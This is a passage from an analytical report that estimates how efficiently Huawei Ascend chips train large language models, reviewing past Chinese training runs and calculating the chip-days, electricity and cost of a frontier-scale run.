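The Pangu team trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters and activates 39 billion of them per token, on about 6,000 Ascend 910Bs. The team reports a utilisation of 30.0 per cent, up from 18.9 per cent on 4,000 chips before its improvements. It achieved this by overlapping communication with computation, managing memory more finely, cutting the time chips spent waiting for CPUs, and merging small operations into larger ones. It had also simulated about 10,000 possible model designs and chosen one that ran well on Ascends, so a developer with a less suitable design might do worse.

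The team also reports a speed of 1.46 million tokens per second. By the six-FLOP rule, that speed requires 6 × (39 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.46 × 10<sup>6</sup>) = 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. The 6,000 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 2.26 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so utilisation by this rule is 15 per cent, half of what the team reports. The same calculation for the earlier system gives 9.5 per cent, also half the reported figure. The most likely explanation is that Huawei counted computation that the rule leaves out, especially attention.

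The training-time formula must use total FLOP and utilisation figures that are counted the same way. When total FLOP comes from the six-FLOP rule, as it does for Kimi K3, the matching utilisation for a Pangu-like run is 0.15. At that utilisation, the example run on 100,000 chips takes 86 days instead of 43. Epoch AI already assumes a utilisation when it derives totals from hardware and training time, and 0.3 may be a better match for those totals.

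A second measurement comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 system. Their work included continued pre-training and fine-tuning, which update all 1.6 trillion parameters and use the same forward and backward passes as pre-training. They started from an open-source recipe that reached 11.67 per cent utilisation and raised this to 34.22 per cent.

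Li and colleagues first found that communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' working time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 25 percentage points of this, the pipeline for 19, and expert parallelism for less than 8. The low figure for expert parallelism suggests that the supernode's links are fast enough, since expert traffic usually overwhelms slower networks. Limited memory caused some of the remaining communication. Each die of a 910C has only 64 GB, which forced the team to split attention layers into four slices. They later used two slices, which reduced communication, and moved some of the running statistics into the servers' ordinary memory.

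The arithmetic units were also idle for reasons unrelated to the network. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept them busy over 90 per cent of the time. The backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which took more computing time than any other operation, kept them busy less than 10 per cent of the time because the chip was mostly moving data.

Published figures for Nvidia clusters are higher, but most are not directly comparable. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent of 16-bit peak for Llama 3.1-405B on up to 16,000 H100s. That model is dense, so it has no mixture-of-experts traffic and spends most of its time on matrix multiplication. Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 per cent covers different kinds of models.

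DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, is a much closer match for Pangu Ultra MoE. DeepSeek reported that pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million H800 hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links. Each H800 therefore processed about 1,540 tokens per second, compared with 243 for each 910B in Huawei's run. The Nvidia chip was 6.3 times as fast in practice, although its peak 16-bit speed is only 2.6 times as high.

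Most of that difference comes from the number format. An H800 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and DeepSeek trained largely in 8-bit. By the six-FLOP rule, the H800s reached 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak and the 910Bs 15 per cent of their 16-bit peak. These shares are close, so the 910Bs were slower mainly because their peak speed was lower and they had no 8-bit mode for training.

### Failures and lost time

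Goodput depends on how often chips fail and how often the developer saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. The share of time lost is roughly

lost share ≈ s ÷ t + t ÷ 2F + r ÷ F

where s is the time to save, t the time between saves, F the average time between failures and r the time to restart. The loss is smallest when t = √(2 × s × F).

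The average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips. The table assumes that each chip fails once every five years, that saving a checkpoint stops the run for 30 seconds, and that restarting takes ten minutes.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 7.3 hours | 21 minutes | 93% |
| 16,000 | 2.7 hours | 13 minutes | 86% |
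| 50,000 | 53 minutes | 7 minutes | 67% |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 5 minutes | 42% |

Meta's experience suggests that one interruption per five years of chip time is about right for Nvidia hardware. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one per 5.8 years of chip time. The run was still productive more than 90 per cent of the time, a little better than the table's figure for 16,000 chips.

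Restart time matters most in the largest clusters. With 100,000 chips, cutting the restart from ten minutes to three would raise goodput from 42 to 69 per cent. Reaching the 90 per cent in the earlier example at that size would require each save to take about three seconds and each restart one minute. A developer could do this by keeping copies of the model in the memory of neighbouring servers and having spare machines ready, but the engineering is difficult.

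There is little evidence on Ascend goodput. Cunningham's model assumes a range of 40 to 75 per cent, which roughly agrees with the table for clusters of 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70 per cent, but gives no starting figure. Li and colleagues completed 800 training steps with no faulty steps, using 128 processors and the smaller V4-Flash model. If each processor failed once every five years, a group that small would have a failure only about once every two weeks, so the test provides little evidence about a cluster of 50,000.

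Some errors do not stop the run, because a chip can return a wrong number without reporting a fault. The chips add their gradients together, so the mistake spreads to every copy of the weights. Engineers may notice only when the model's error rate jumps, and then have to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault. Meituan says it guarded against such errors when training LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips by making calculations exactly repeatable and checking memory for flipped bits.

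### Huawei's software and its gaps

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, includes the drivers that control the chips, a library of ready-made operations, and the software that chips use to communicate. Adapters connect it to PyTorch, the framework most developers use to write their models. Zuo and colleagues claim that these adapters make moving existing programs to Ascend "almost friction-free".

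Blablová and Rahman write, however, that outside developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei introduced CANN in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. The company has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them adapt their training programs.

The most detailed account is *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), which describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910s. The software needed twelve changes to its source code before both versions worked. In one defect, the software merged data streams that should have stayed separate when the model was split into a pipeline, so the model produced wrong output without any error message. Yu also had to turn off two features meant to speed up parallel work because they did not work with the model that handled images. Under sustained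 load, chip faults occasionally crashed the program, so Yu added a monitor to restart it.

Yu's study covers only inference on one server, and many of the defects were in Huawei's plug-in for a popular inference program, which training does not use. The study is still relevant because training and inference rely on the same underlying operations and communication library. Yu attributes many of the failures to Huawei having tested the common configurations but not the combinations. A frontier training run combines several kinds of parallelism with a new model design, so it is likely to run into the same problem.

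Li and colleagues show how large the gap is and how developers can narrow it. PyTorch broke one training step into 206,503 operations, more than half of which lasted under 20 microseconds, and many of the small ones spent most of their time moving data. Merging the pieces of one common function made it nearly nine times as fast. The team also built an AI agent that rewrites Ascend code, tests the result and keeps the improvements. It made 14 operations twice as fast on average, although the sparse-attention code improved by only about 20 per cent. If agents can do more of this work, Huawei's shortage of experienced programmers will matter less than a similar shortage did in CUDA's early years.

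### How many Ascends match one GB300

Cunningham estimates that a GB300, which pairs Nvidia's B300 accelerator with an Nvidia CPU, delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of an Ascend 910C or 950DT. He puts the GB300's raw computing speed at about five times that of the 950DT. The rest of the estimated gap comes from the 30 per cent utilisation in Huawei's Pangu training run and an allowance for failures and delays.

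His estimates for a run the size of Kimi K3 show how much the second part matters. He calculates that the run would take about 49 days on 50,000 950DTs and about five on 50,000 GB300s. For his total of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Ascends would deliver 11 per cent of their 8-bit peak and the GB300s 25 per cent. He therefore assumes that Nvidia's chips achieve more than twice the share of their peak that the Ascends do.

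The token speeds of the DeepSeek and Pangu runs support a ratio in this range for the 910C. A B300 has about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H800, and a 910C has twice the speed of a 910B. If the newer chips are as efficient as the older ones, a B300 would process about 3,500 tokens per second and a 910C about 490, a ratio of 7.2. Those speeds leave out time lost to failures. If Nvidia's cluster has a goodput of 90 per cent, the ratio would be 8 with an Ascend goodput of about 81 per cent, 10 with 65 per cent, and 16 with 40 per cent, the bottom of Cunningham's range.

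The same estimate looks too pessimistic for the 950DT, which can train in 8 bits. If it used the same share of its 8-bit peak for training as the H800 did, the ratio would fall to the raw gap of 4.5. A goodput of 60 to 75 per cent, against 90 per cent for Nvidia, would raise it to between five and seven. Cunningham's figure of 11 per cent is what a 950DT would deliver if it trained in 16 bits, at 30 per cent utilisation and 75 per cent goodput.

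The main uncertainty is therefore whether 8-bit training works well on the 950. The chip has faster memory and links than the 910C, which should help. But it introduces a new way of writing programs, and the version with fast memory was due only in late 2026, so developers have had little time to find its faults. A ratio of ten is reasonable for the first large runs on 950DTs, and five to seven once the software has matured.

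## What has been trained on these chips so far

Completed training runs are the best check on the estimates for older-node chips. The largest known runs on Chinese chips used about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly half as much as GPT-4's training run.

### The 7nm chips behind GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, when no other public model matched it. OpenAI declined to describe the hardware, but SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that the company had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. TSMC made the A100 on its N7 process, which uses DUV light for every layer.

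The reported numbers for GPT-4 are consistent with each other. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running at a third of their peak would deliver 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. At that speed, the 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's training would take 94 days. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI's estimate also relies on second-hand reports.

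A 7nm-class process without EUV could therefore make chips good enough to train a frontier model in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910B is on paper about 20 per cent faster than the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. But OpenAI also had TSMC's yields, Nvidia's software and as many chips as it could pay for when it trained GPT-4, and frontier training runs have since grown. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

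### Runs on Ascends before LongCat-2.0

The table lists the main runs on Ascends, or on unnamed Chinese chips that were probably Ascends. The FLOP figures come from the six-FLOP rule and cover pre-training only. For every completed run, the developer is the only source on which chips it used.

| Model | Date | Work done on Chinese chips | Estimated FLOP | Share of Grok 4's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
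| TeleChat2-115B (China Telecom) | 2024 | All training | 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.4% |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | All training | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1% |
| R2 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | Failed attempts | Unknown | Unknown |
| TeleChat3-MoE, largest version | 2025 | All training | About 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.7% |
| GLM-Image (Z.ai) | January 2026 | Training from an existing language model | Under 10<sup>24</sup> | Under 0.2% |
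| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Inference, possibly some training | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.9% |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | All training | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.0% |

The first large claim came from China Telecom, a state-owned operator, which announced in 2024 that it had trained TeleChat2-115B and an unnamed trillion-parameter model on tens of thousands of Chinese chips, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. It did not name the supplier, but had earlier said that it used Ascend chips. China Telecom says it trained the smaller model on 10 trillion tokens, which implies about a third of GPT-4's training compute.

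Other companies could not get enough chips to try. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to train a language model on 910Bs and ordered more than 100,000 Ascends in 2024. It had received fewer than 30,000 by July and could not set a date for the model.

China Telecom's next series is better documented. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes three models trained from start to finish on Ascends, the largest on 8,192 chips. Some of the report's contributors work at Huawei. The largest model has 1,119 billion parameters and uses nine of the 385 experts in each layer for a given token. The layer sizes imply about 47 million parameters per expert, so the unused experts hold about 1,080 billion parameters and roughly 37 billion are active. The report does not specify how much text the model trained on, but if it was as much as Kimi K2, the run took about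 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Liu and colleagues give no overall utilisation and no test scores, so it is hard to judge from their report how efficient the run was or how good the models are. The report is more useful on what goes wrong. The Ascend's firmware slows the chip's clock to save power when operations become very short. Mixture-of-experts training launches many short operations, so the chips kept slowing down during the run. Changing that setting raised throughput by 25 to 30 per cent on 4,096 chips. In another project, the model's error rate diverged between two makes of hardware before the main run had started. Engineers traced this to software that applied a routine correction to the weights inconsistently. Both faults were in Huawei's young software and firmware, and engineers could fix them without a better chip.

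Huawei itself carried out the largest of these early runs. *Import AI 409* (Clark, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the company had trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on more than 8,000 Ascends. Huawei says it used 13.2 trillion tokens. It also trains its openPangu models, including openPangu 2.0, on Ascends. Huawei's own engineers worked on these runs, and the company has an interest in reporting good results, so the runs are better evidence of what the chips can do than of what an ordinary customer would get from them.

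Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator, in January 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend servers with Huawei's MindSpore software. GLM-Image combines a 9-billion-parameter language model that plans the picture with a 7-billion-parameter network that draws it. Z.ai built the language model from an existing one, so the claim does not cover all of GLM-Image's training. The run was also small, since even 10 trillion tokens passing through all 16 billion parameters would need only about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

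### DeepSeek's use of Ascends

The clearest reported failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to August 2025 reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, DeepSeek could not complete a single successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The reports attributed the failure to unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

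It is unclear from these second-hand reports which stage of training failed. R2's predecessor, R1, was made by adding a large amount of reinforcement learning to an existing model, so the failed runs may not have been pre-training. The causes listed in the reports do match the problems other developers describe. Pangu Ultra had already finished training by then, so Ascends could complete a large run, though perhaps not yet for an outside developer with its own model design and deadline.

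DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend chips. It has not said which chips it used for pre-training. Shen (2026) writes in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. Cunningham notes that Reuters later reported some use of Ascend chips in training, and that Huawei did not specify a stage in its statement.

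According to a leaked transcript of a July meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham concludes that a fleet of this size could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but that the allocation does not show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends.

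The fleet would have been large enough to pre-train V4-Pro. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the model was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with 49 billion active parameters. If the 16,000 accelerators were 910Cs and ran at 15 per cent of peak, the rate Huawei's Pangu run reached when calculated the same way, they would need about 60 days, plus time lost to failures. The number of chips therefore doesn't show whether V4-Pro was trained on them. Cunningham believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. If he is right, their choice is evidence that Ascends remain harder to use, because both companies would gain politically from announcing a fully domestic model.

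Huawei and its partners have since post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 910Cs. *SLAI T-Rex* reports the utilisation figures from this work. They started from a finished model, so the work does not settle the question about pre-training.

### Meituan's claims for LongCat-2.0

Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active on average. Meituan says it trained the model from scratch on more than 35 trillion tokens, using more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators and no Nvidia chips.

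Reuters, in a report carried as The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, gave the number of chips as Meituan's own claim, as did the Chinese site DoNews on the day of the launch. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* instead attributes the number to Chinese media and online inference. Shen quotes Meituan's phrase "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", which cannot be literally true. Each superpod has up to 48 machines, so at eight accelerators a machine, 50,000 accelerators would fill about 130 superpods.

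Meituan designed the model to suit its hardware. The router sends easy tokens to experts that do no computation, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion. Another 135 billion parameters store common token sequences, which replaces some calculation with lookups. Cunningham reports that Meituan divided the work among its chips in six ways and that the superpods raised throughput by about 30 per cent.

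Meituan presented LongCat-2.0 as China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware, but China Telecom had claimed one in 2024, and its TeleChat3 report describes another. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model to complete full training on such chips. That is correct by parameters, but by FLOP, Huawei's Pangu Ultra was already as large in April 2025. LongCat-2.0 stands out because an outside customer trained it, on about six times as many accelerators as either Huawei or China Telecom reported for a single run.

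### Reconstructing the run

Cunningham estimates that LongCat-2.0 took 6 × (4.8 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He assumes 910B-class chips and a utilisation of 30 per cent, the Pangu figure. Lost time is the other unknown, and he allows for a goodput of 40 to 75 per cent. A goodput of 60 per cent and a 16-bit peak of 3.76 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second give

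1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (3.76 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.3 × 0.6 × 86,400) = 1.7 million accelerator-days

That is his base case. Spread over 50,000 chips, it comes to 34 days, close to his figure of about 33. His goodput range gives 27 to 51 days.

Meituan's throughput gives a similar estimate. According to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), the company reported a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days without interruptions. A goodput of 67 per cent, the earlier estimate for a cluster of 50,000, would raise that limit to 52 days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), an unverified summary of Meituan's engineering notes, says the run took more than a month.

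The throughput also gives a rough measure of efficiency. A trillion tokens a day is 11.6 million a second, which requires 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second by the six-FLOP rule. That is 18 per cent of the combined peak of 50,000 910Bs, compared with 15 per cent for Huawei's Pangu run on 6,000. If Meituan's numbers are accurate, a cluster eight times as large lost no efficiency in normal running. This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone planning a larger run.

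At launch, Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, put pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours", which looks too low. Even at 30 per cent of their peak, 910Bs would need about 25 million hours for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Cunningham's estimate, given in days, converts to 41 million hours. The correct figure must be tens of millions of accelerator-hours, or millions of accelerator-days.

### Which chips, and what is missing

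Meituan did not name its chip supplier, but Shen reports that the company used Huawei's communication library, HCCL, to make training more stable. This strongly suggests that the chips were Huawei Ascends.

Observers disagree about which Ascend chip Meituan used. Meituan said that each accelerator had much less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory was the main bottleneck, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*. Cunningham argues that this rules out the 950 series and the 910C, which has 128 GB, and leaves the 910B, which has 64 GB. xyzlabs relays a competing inference that the chips were 910Cs, based on network speed and the 64 GB of memory attached to each die.

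Both could be partly right. A 910C contains two dies like the 910B's, and software can treat them as separate devices. If Meituan counted dies, its 50,000 accelerators were 25,000 910Cs with the same combined peak speed. The superpods support this reading, because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which is built from 910Cs, also has 48 servers. Meituan is less likely to have had 50,000 complete 910Cs, because its reported throughput would then be only 9 per cent of their peak.

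According to Cunningham, the actual duration, utilisation, failure rate and time lost to saving and recovery are undisclosed. xyzlabs reports utilisation above 30 per cent, citing a Chinese article about the launch, but does not define it. The published improvements are all relative. Meituan says it cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent and raised utilisation by a factor of 1.5. Cunningham attributes the same two numbers to Huawei, so the two accounts probably repeat a single claim.

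Meituan disclosed more about an earlier run. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that it pre-trained a 560-billion-parameter model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, with the system available 98.48 per cent of the time. That run used about a third as many FLOP as LongCat-2.0's and may have used different chips. Meituan has not given a comparable availability figure for LongCat-2.0, so it is unclear whether a cluster of 50,000 Ascends loses a few per cent of its time or half of it. Meituan says only that it never had to roll back the run or abandon it after a jump in the error rate.

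### How good LongCat-2.0 is

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 was near the frontier in coding. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and on several tests of reasoning and instruction-following it also trailed Gemini and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

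The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured LongCat-2.0 at 78.0 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Meituan had reported 88.9. It gave the model 33.5 on its overall Intelligence Index, according to the copy in LLMBase's *2.0*. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives index scores of 45 for the April preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 53 for the August version, which was still roughly 10 points behind the best closed models. If Artificial Analysis scored all of these models on the same version of the index, LongCat-2.0 was about 30 points behind the frontier within two months of its release.

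That assumption matters because the index changes. Opper's *LongCat 2.0* listed the model at 19.7 in September, with the same coding and GPQA scores as before, so Artificial Analysis had probably revised the index. Cunningham places LongCat-2.0 level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is respectable but well short of the leading models.

Supporters point to the model's popularity instead. Before its release, it ran anonymously on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and became one of the three most used models there. xyzlabs considers this better evidence than benchmarks because developers were paying to use the model. But Tabbit describes the anonymous version as free, and developers will use a free model for a lot of work that they wouldn't pay to do with a better one.

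The weak scores are not good evidence about the chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of parameters as Meituan's model, almost as many active parameters and about as much training text, yet its April preview scored more than 11 points higher. The August version gained another eight points without being larger. Differences of that size can come from data and post-training, where Meituan, whose LongCat team dates only from 2023, has less experience than DeepSeek. A fault in the hardware or its software could also have damaged the model, but Meituan describes checks for such faults, and nobody has found signs of one.

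### Whose silicon the runs used

Meituan calls its accelerators domestic, but that does not establish where the dies were made. If the accelerators were Huawei 910Bs or 910Cs, some or all of their dies may have come from Huawei's stock made by TSMC. The origin of the dies is also uncertain for the TeleChat, Pangu Ultra and GLM-Image training runs. Independent testers can measure LongCat-2.0's abilities, but they cannot tell from its weights which chips trained it or which factory made those chips.

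SMIC could have made 50,000 working dies of the 910B's size in less than four days, even with the low estimate of its capacity and 0.2 defects per cm². Memory is a greater concern because the 910B and 910C rely mainly on foreign HBM. Meituan therefore very probably trained LongCat-2.0 with Korean memory, even if every logic die was Chinese.

A holdout could repeat these runs with the Ascend chips it already owned. Its later chips would have to resemble the Ascend 950, but none of the completed pre-training runs in the table is known to have used that chip.

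## What a frontier run would cost in chips, time, power and money

The largest known runs on Chinese chips used about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the time, electricity and money needed for a larger run have to be calculated. With the inputs below, repeating Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 11 months, use 1.2 TWh of electricity and cost about $1.2 billion. Nvidia B300s would do the same work for about a fifth of the money and electricity.

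### The inputs

| Input | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for training (PFLOPS) | 0.75 (16-bit) | 1 (8-bit) | 4.5 (8-bit) |
| Utilisation, smallest target | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Utilisation, larger targets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Goodput | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Power per chip, with its share of the system | 1.5 kW | 1.6 kW | 2.2 kW |
| Price per card | $16,400 | $37,300 | $53,000 |
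| Price with server and network | $26,000 | $59,000 | $84,000 |

Utilisation is 0.15 for the smallest target, which is based on the six-FLOP rule, and 0.3 for the larger ones, which are based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The middle target has 50 times as many FLOP as the smallest but needs only 25 times as many chip-days, because its utilisation is twice as high. Using the same utilisation for all three chips may overstate the performance of the 950DT, which has not been used for a large training run.

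The goodput of 0.6 is Cunningham's base case for LongCat-2.0, and 0.9 is about what Meta achieved on Nvidia chips.

The 950DT's peak speed depends on the system it is installed in. Huawei's published specifications for an eight-chip server work out to 0.8 PFLOPS per chip at 8-bit precision and 0.43 at 16-bit. Its supernode specifications imply about 1 PFLOPS per chip at 8-bit.

The power figures include the processors, switches and optics around each chip, but not building cooling, which might add a fifth or more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts a CloudMatrix 384 at 559 kW, or 1.46 kW per 910C, and Nvidia's GB200 rack at 145 kW, or 2 kW per chip. The B300 is rated 200 watts higher than the chip in the GB200.

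Huawei has not published a power figure for the 950DT. Its Atlas 950 page lists a 100 kW power supply for a cabinet of 64 chips, which allows about 1.6 kW per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster touting 1 FP4 ZettaFLOPS performance* notes that a full supernode also has 32 communications cabinets, so the real draw per chip could be higher. It could also be much lower, at about 0.7 kW, based on Cunningham's estimate that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, which is roughly three times as fast.

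The Ascend prices are from September 2026. *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report in Mint, puts the 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan and the 910C at more than 110,000. *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on finanzen.net, converts these to $37,300 and $16,400. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) puts the B300 at about $53,000 a card and estimates $530,000 for an eight-card server. It also uses Epoch AI's finding that servers make up 71 per cent of a training cluster's cost and networking 19 per cent. Applying the same proportions to the Ascends gives the last row, which may be too low for the 910C because its supernode needs unusually many optical parts.

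### One run, step by step

A 950DT delivers 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, or 1.56 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. The middle target therefore takes

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.56 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 32 million chip-days

A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 322 days. At 1.6 kW for 24 hours a day, 32 million chip-days use 1.2 TWh.

The hardware cost depends on how long the cluster lasts. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $59,000 and lasts five years, it costs $32 a day, and the hardware for the run costs $1.04 billion. Electricity at 10 cents per kWh, probably more than a large Chinese user would pay, adds $0.12 billion.

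The same steps give the results for the other chips and targets.

| Target (FLOP) | Chip | Chip-days (millions) | 50,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | Electricity (TWh) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 910C | 1.7 | 34 days | 17 days | 3 days | 0.06 | $30 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 950DT | 1.3 | 26 days | 13 days | 3 days | 0.05 | $47 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | B300 | 0.19 | 4 days | 2 days | 9 hours | 0.01 | $10 million |
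| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 910C | 43 | 2.3 years | 14 months | 86 days | 1.5 | $0.76 billion |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 950DT | 32 | 1.8 years | 11 months | 64 days | 1.2 | $1.2 billion |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | B300 | 4.8 | 95 days | 48 days | 10 days | 0.25 | $0.24 billion |
| 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 910C | 430 | 23 years | 12 years | 2.3 years | 15 | $7.6 billion |
| 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 950DT | 320 | 18 years | 9 years | 1.8 years | 12 | $12 billion |
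| 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | B300 | 48 | 2.6 years | 16 months | 95 days | 2.5 | $2.4 billion |

The costs cover only the chip time the run uses. A developer must still pay for the whole cluster up front, about $5.9 billion for 100,000 950DTs. The table also leaves out staff, data and buildings. At the American rule of thumb of roughly $10 million per megawatt, a 160 MW data centre would cost about $1.6 billion, but it would outlast several generations of chips.

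The column for 500,000 chips is the least realistic. At one failure per chip every five years, the cluster would have a failure about every five minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, it would make no progress. Goodput would reach about 67 per cent if saving a checkpoint took three seconds and restarting took one minute, but nobody has shown that on Ascends. Huawei will also make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so a developer would have to wait for later output or mix in 950PRs.

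### Comparison with a published estimate

Cunningham's estimate of 49 days for a run the size of Kimi K3 on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs has a range of 33 to 146 days. With his total of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a utilisation of 0.15, the inputs above give

2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.15 × 0.6 × 86,400) = 62 days

This is a quarter longer than his central figure and well inside his range. His 49 days fits 16-bit training at 30 per cent utilisation, and the slow end of his range also suggests 16-bit training. The run would take 147 days at a 16-bit speed of 0.5 PFLOPS, 40 per cent goodput and the 18.9 per cent utilisation that Huawei had before it tuned its Pangu run.

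The two calculations differ more for Nvidia chips. The estimate here is nine days on 50,000 GB300s and his is five, because he assumes a useful share of 25 per cent of peak speed and the figure used here is 13.5 per cent.

He also estimates that the K3-scale run would need 27,000 950DTs to finish in 90 days, or 81,000 to finish in 30. Both come to 2.4 million chip-days, so he assumes that a larger cluster loses no more time to failures than a smaller one, which is optimistic for the 30-day schedule.

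### The inputs that matter most

The table varies one input at a time for the middle target on 100,000 950DTs. The ranges come from measurements and estimates in earlier sections and the alternative prices and power figures above.

| Input | Value used | Range, worst to best | Duration (days) | Cost (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.34 | 830 to 280 | $3.0 to $1.0 |
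| Peak speed (PFLOPS) | 1 | 0.43 (16-bit) to 1 (8-bit) | 760 to 322 | $2.7 to $1.2 |
| Goodput | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.75 | 480 to 260 | $1.7 to $0.9 |
| Chip life | 5 years | 3 to 7 years | 322 | $1.9 to $0.9 |
| Price per card | $37,300 | $37,300 to $20,000 | 322 | $1.2 to $0.7 |
| Power per chip | 1.6 kW | 2 to 0.7 kW | 322 | $1.2 to $1.1 |

Utilisation and number format affect the estimate most, and both depend on software. The utilisation range comes from Li and colleagues' measurements before and after they tuned their software. At the low end of that range, if the developer also had to train in 16 bits and lost 60 per cent of the time to failures, the run would take eight years. With every input at its best, it would take about seven months. The run could exceed the estimate by much more than it could fall short of it. A large training run on 950DTs would narrow the estimate more than new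 information about prices or electricity.

The size of the target training run is more uncertain than any of these inputs. If better algorithms let the holdout use a smaller run, every figure in the table would shrink in proportion.

### Why older chips use more power

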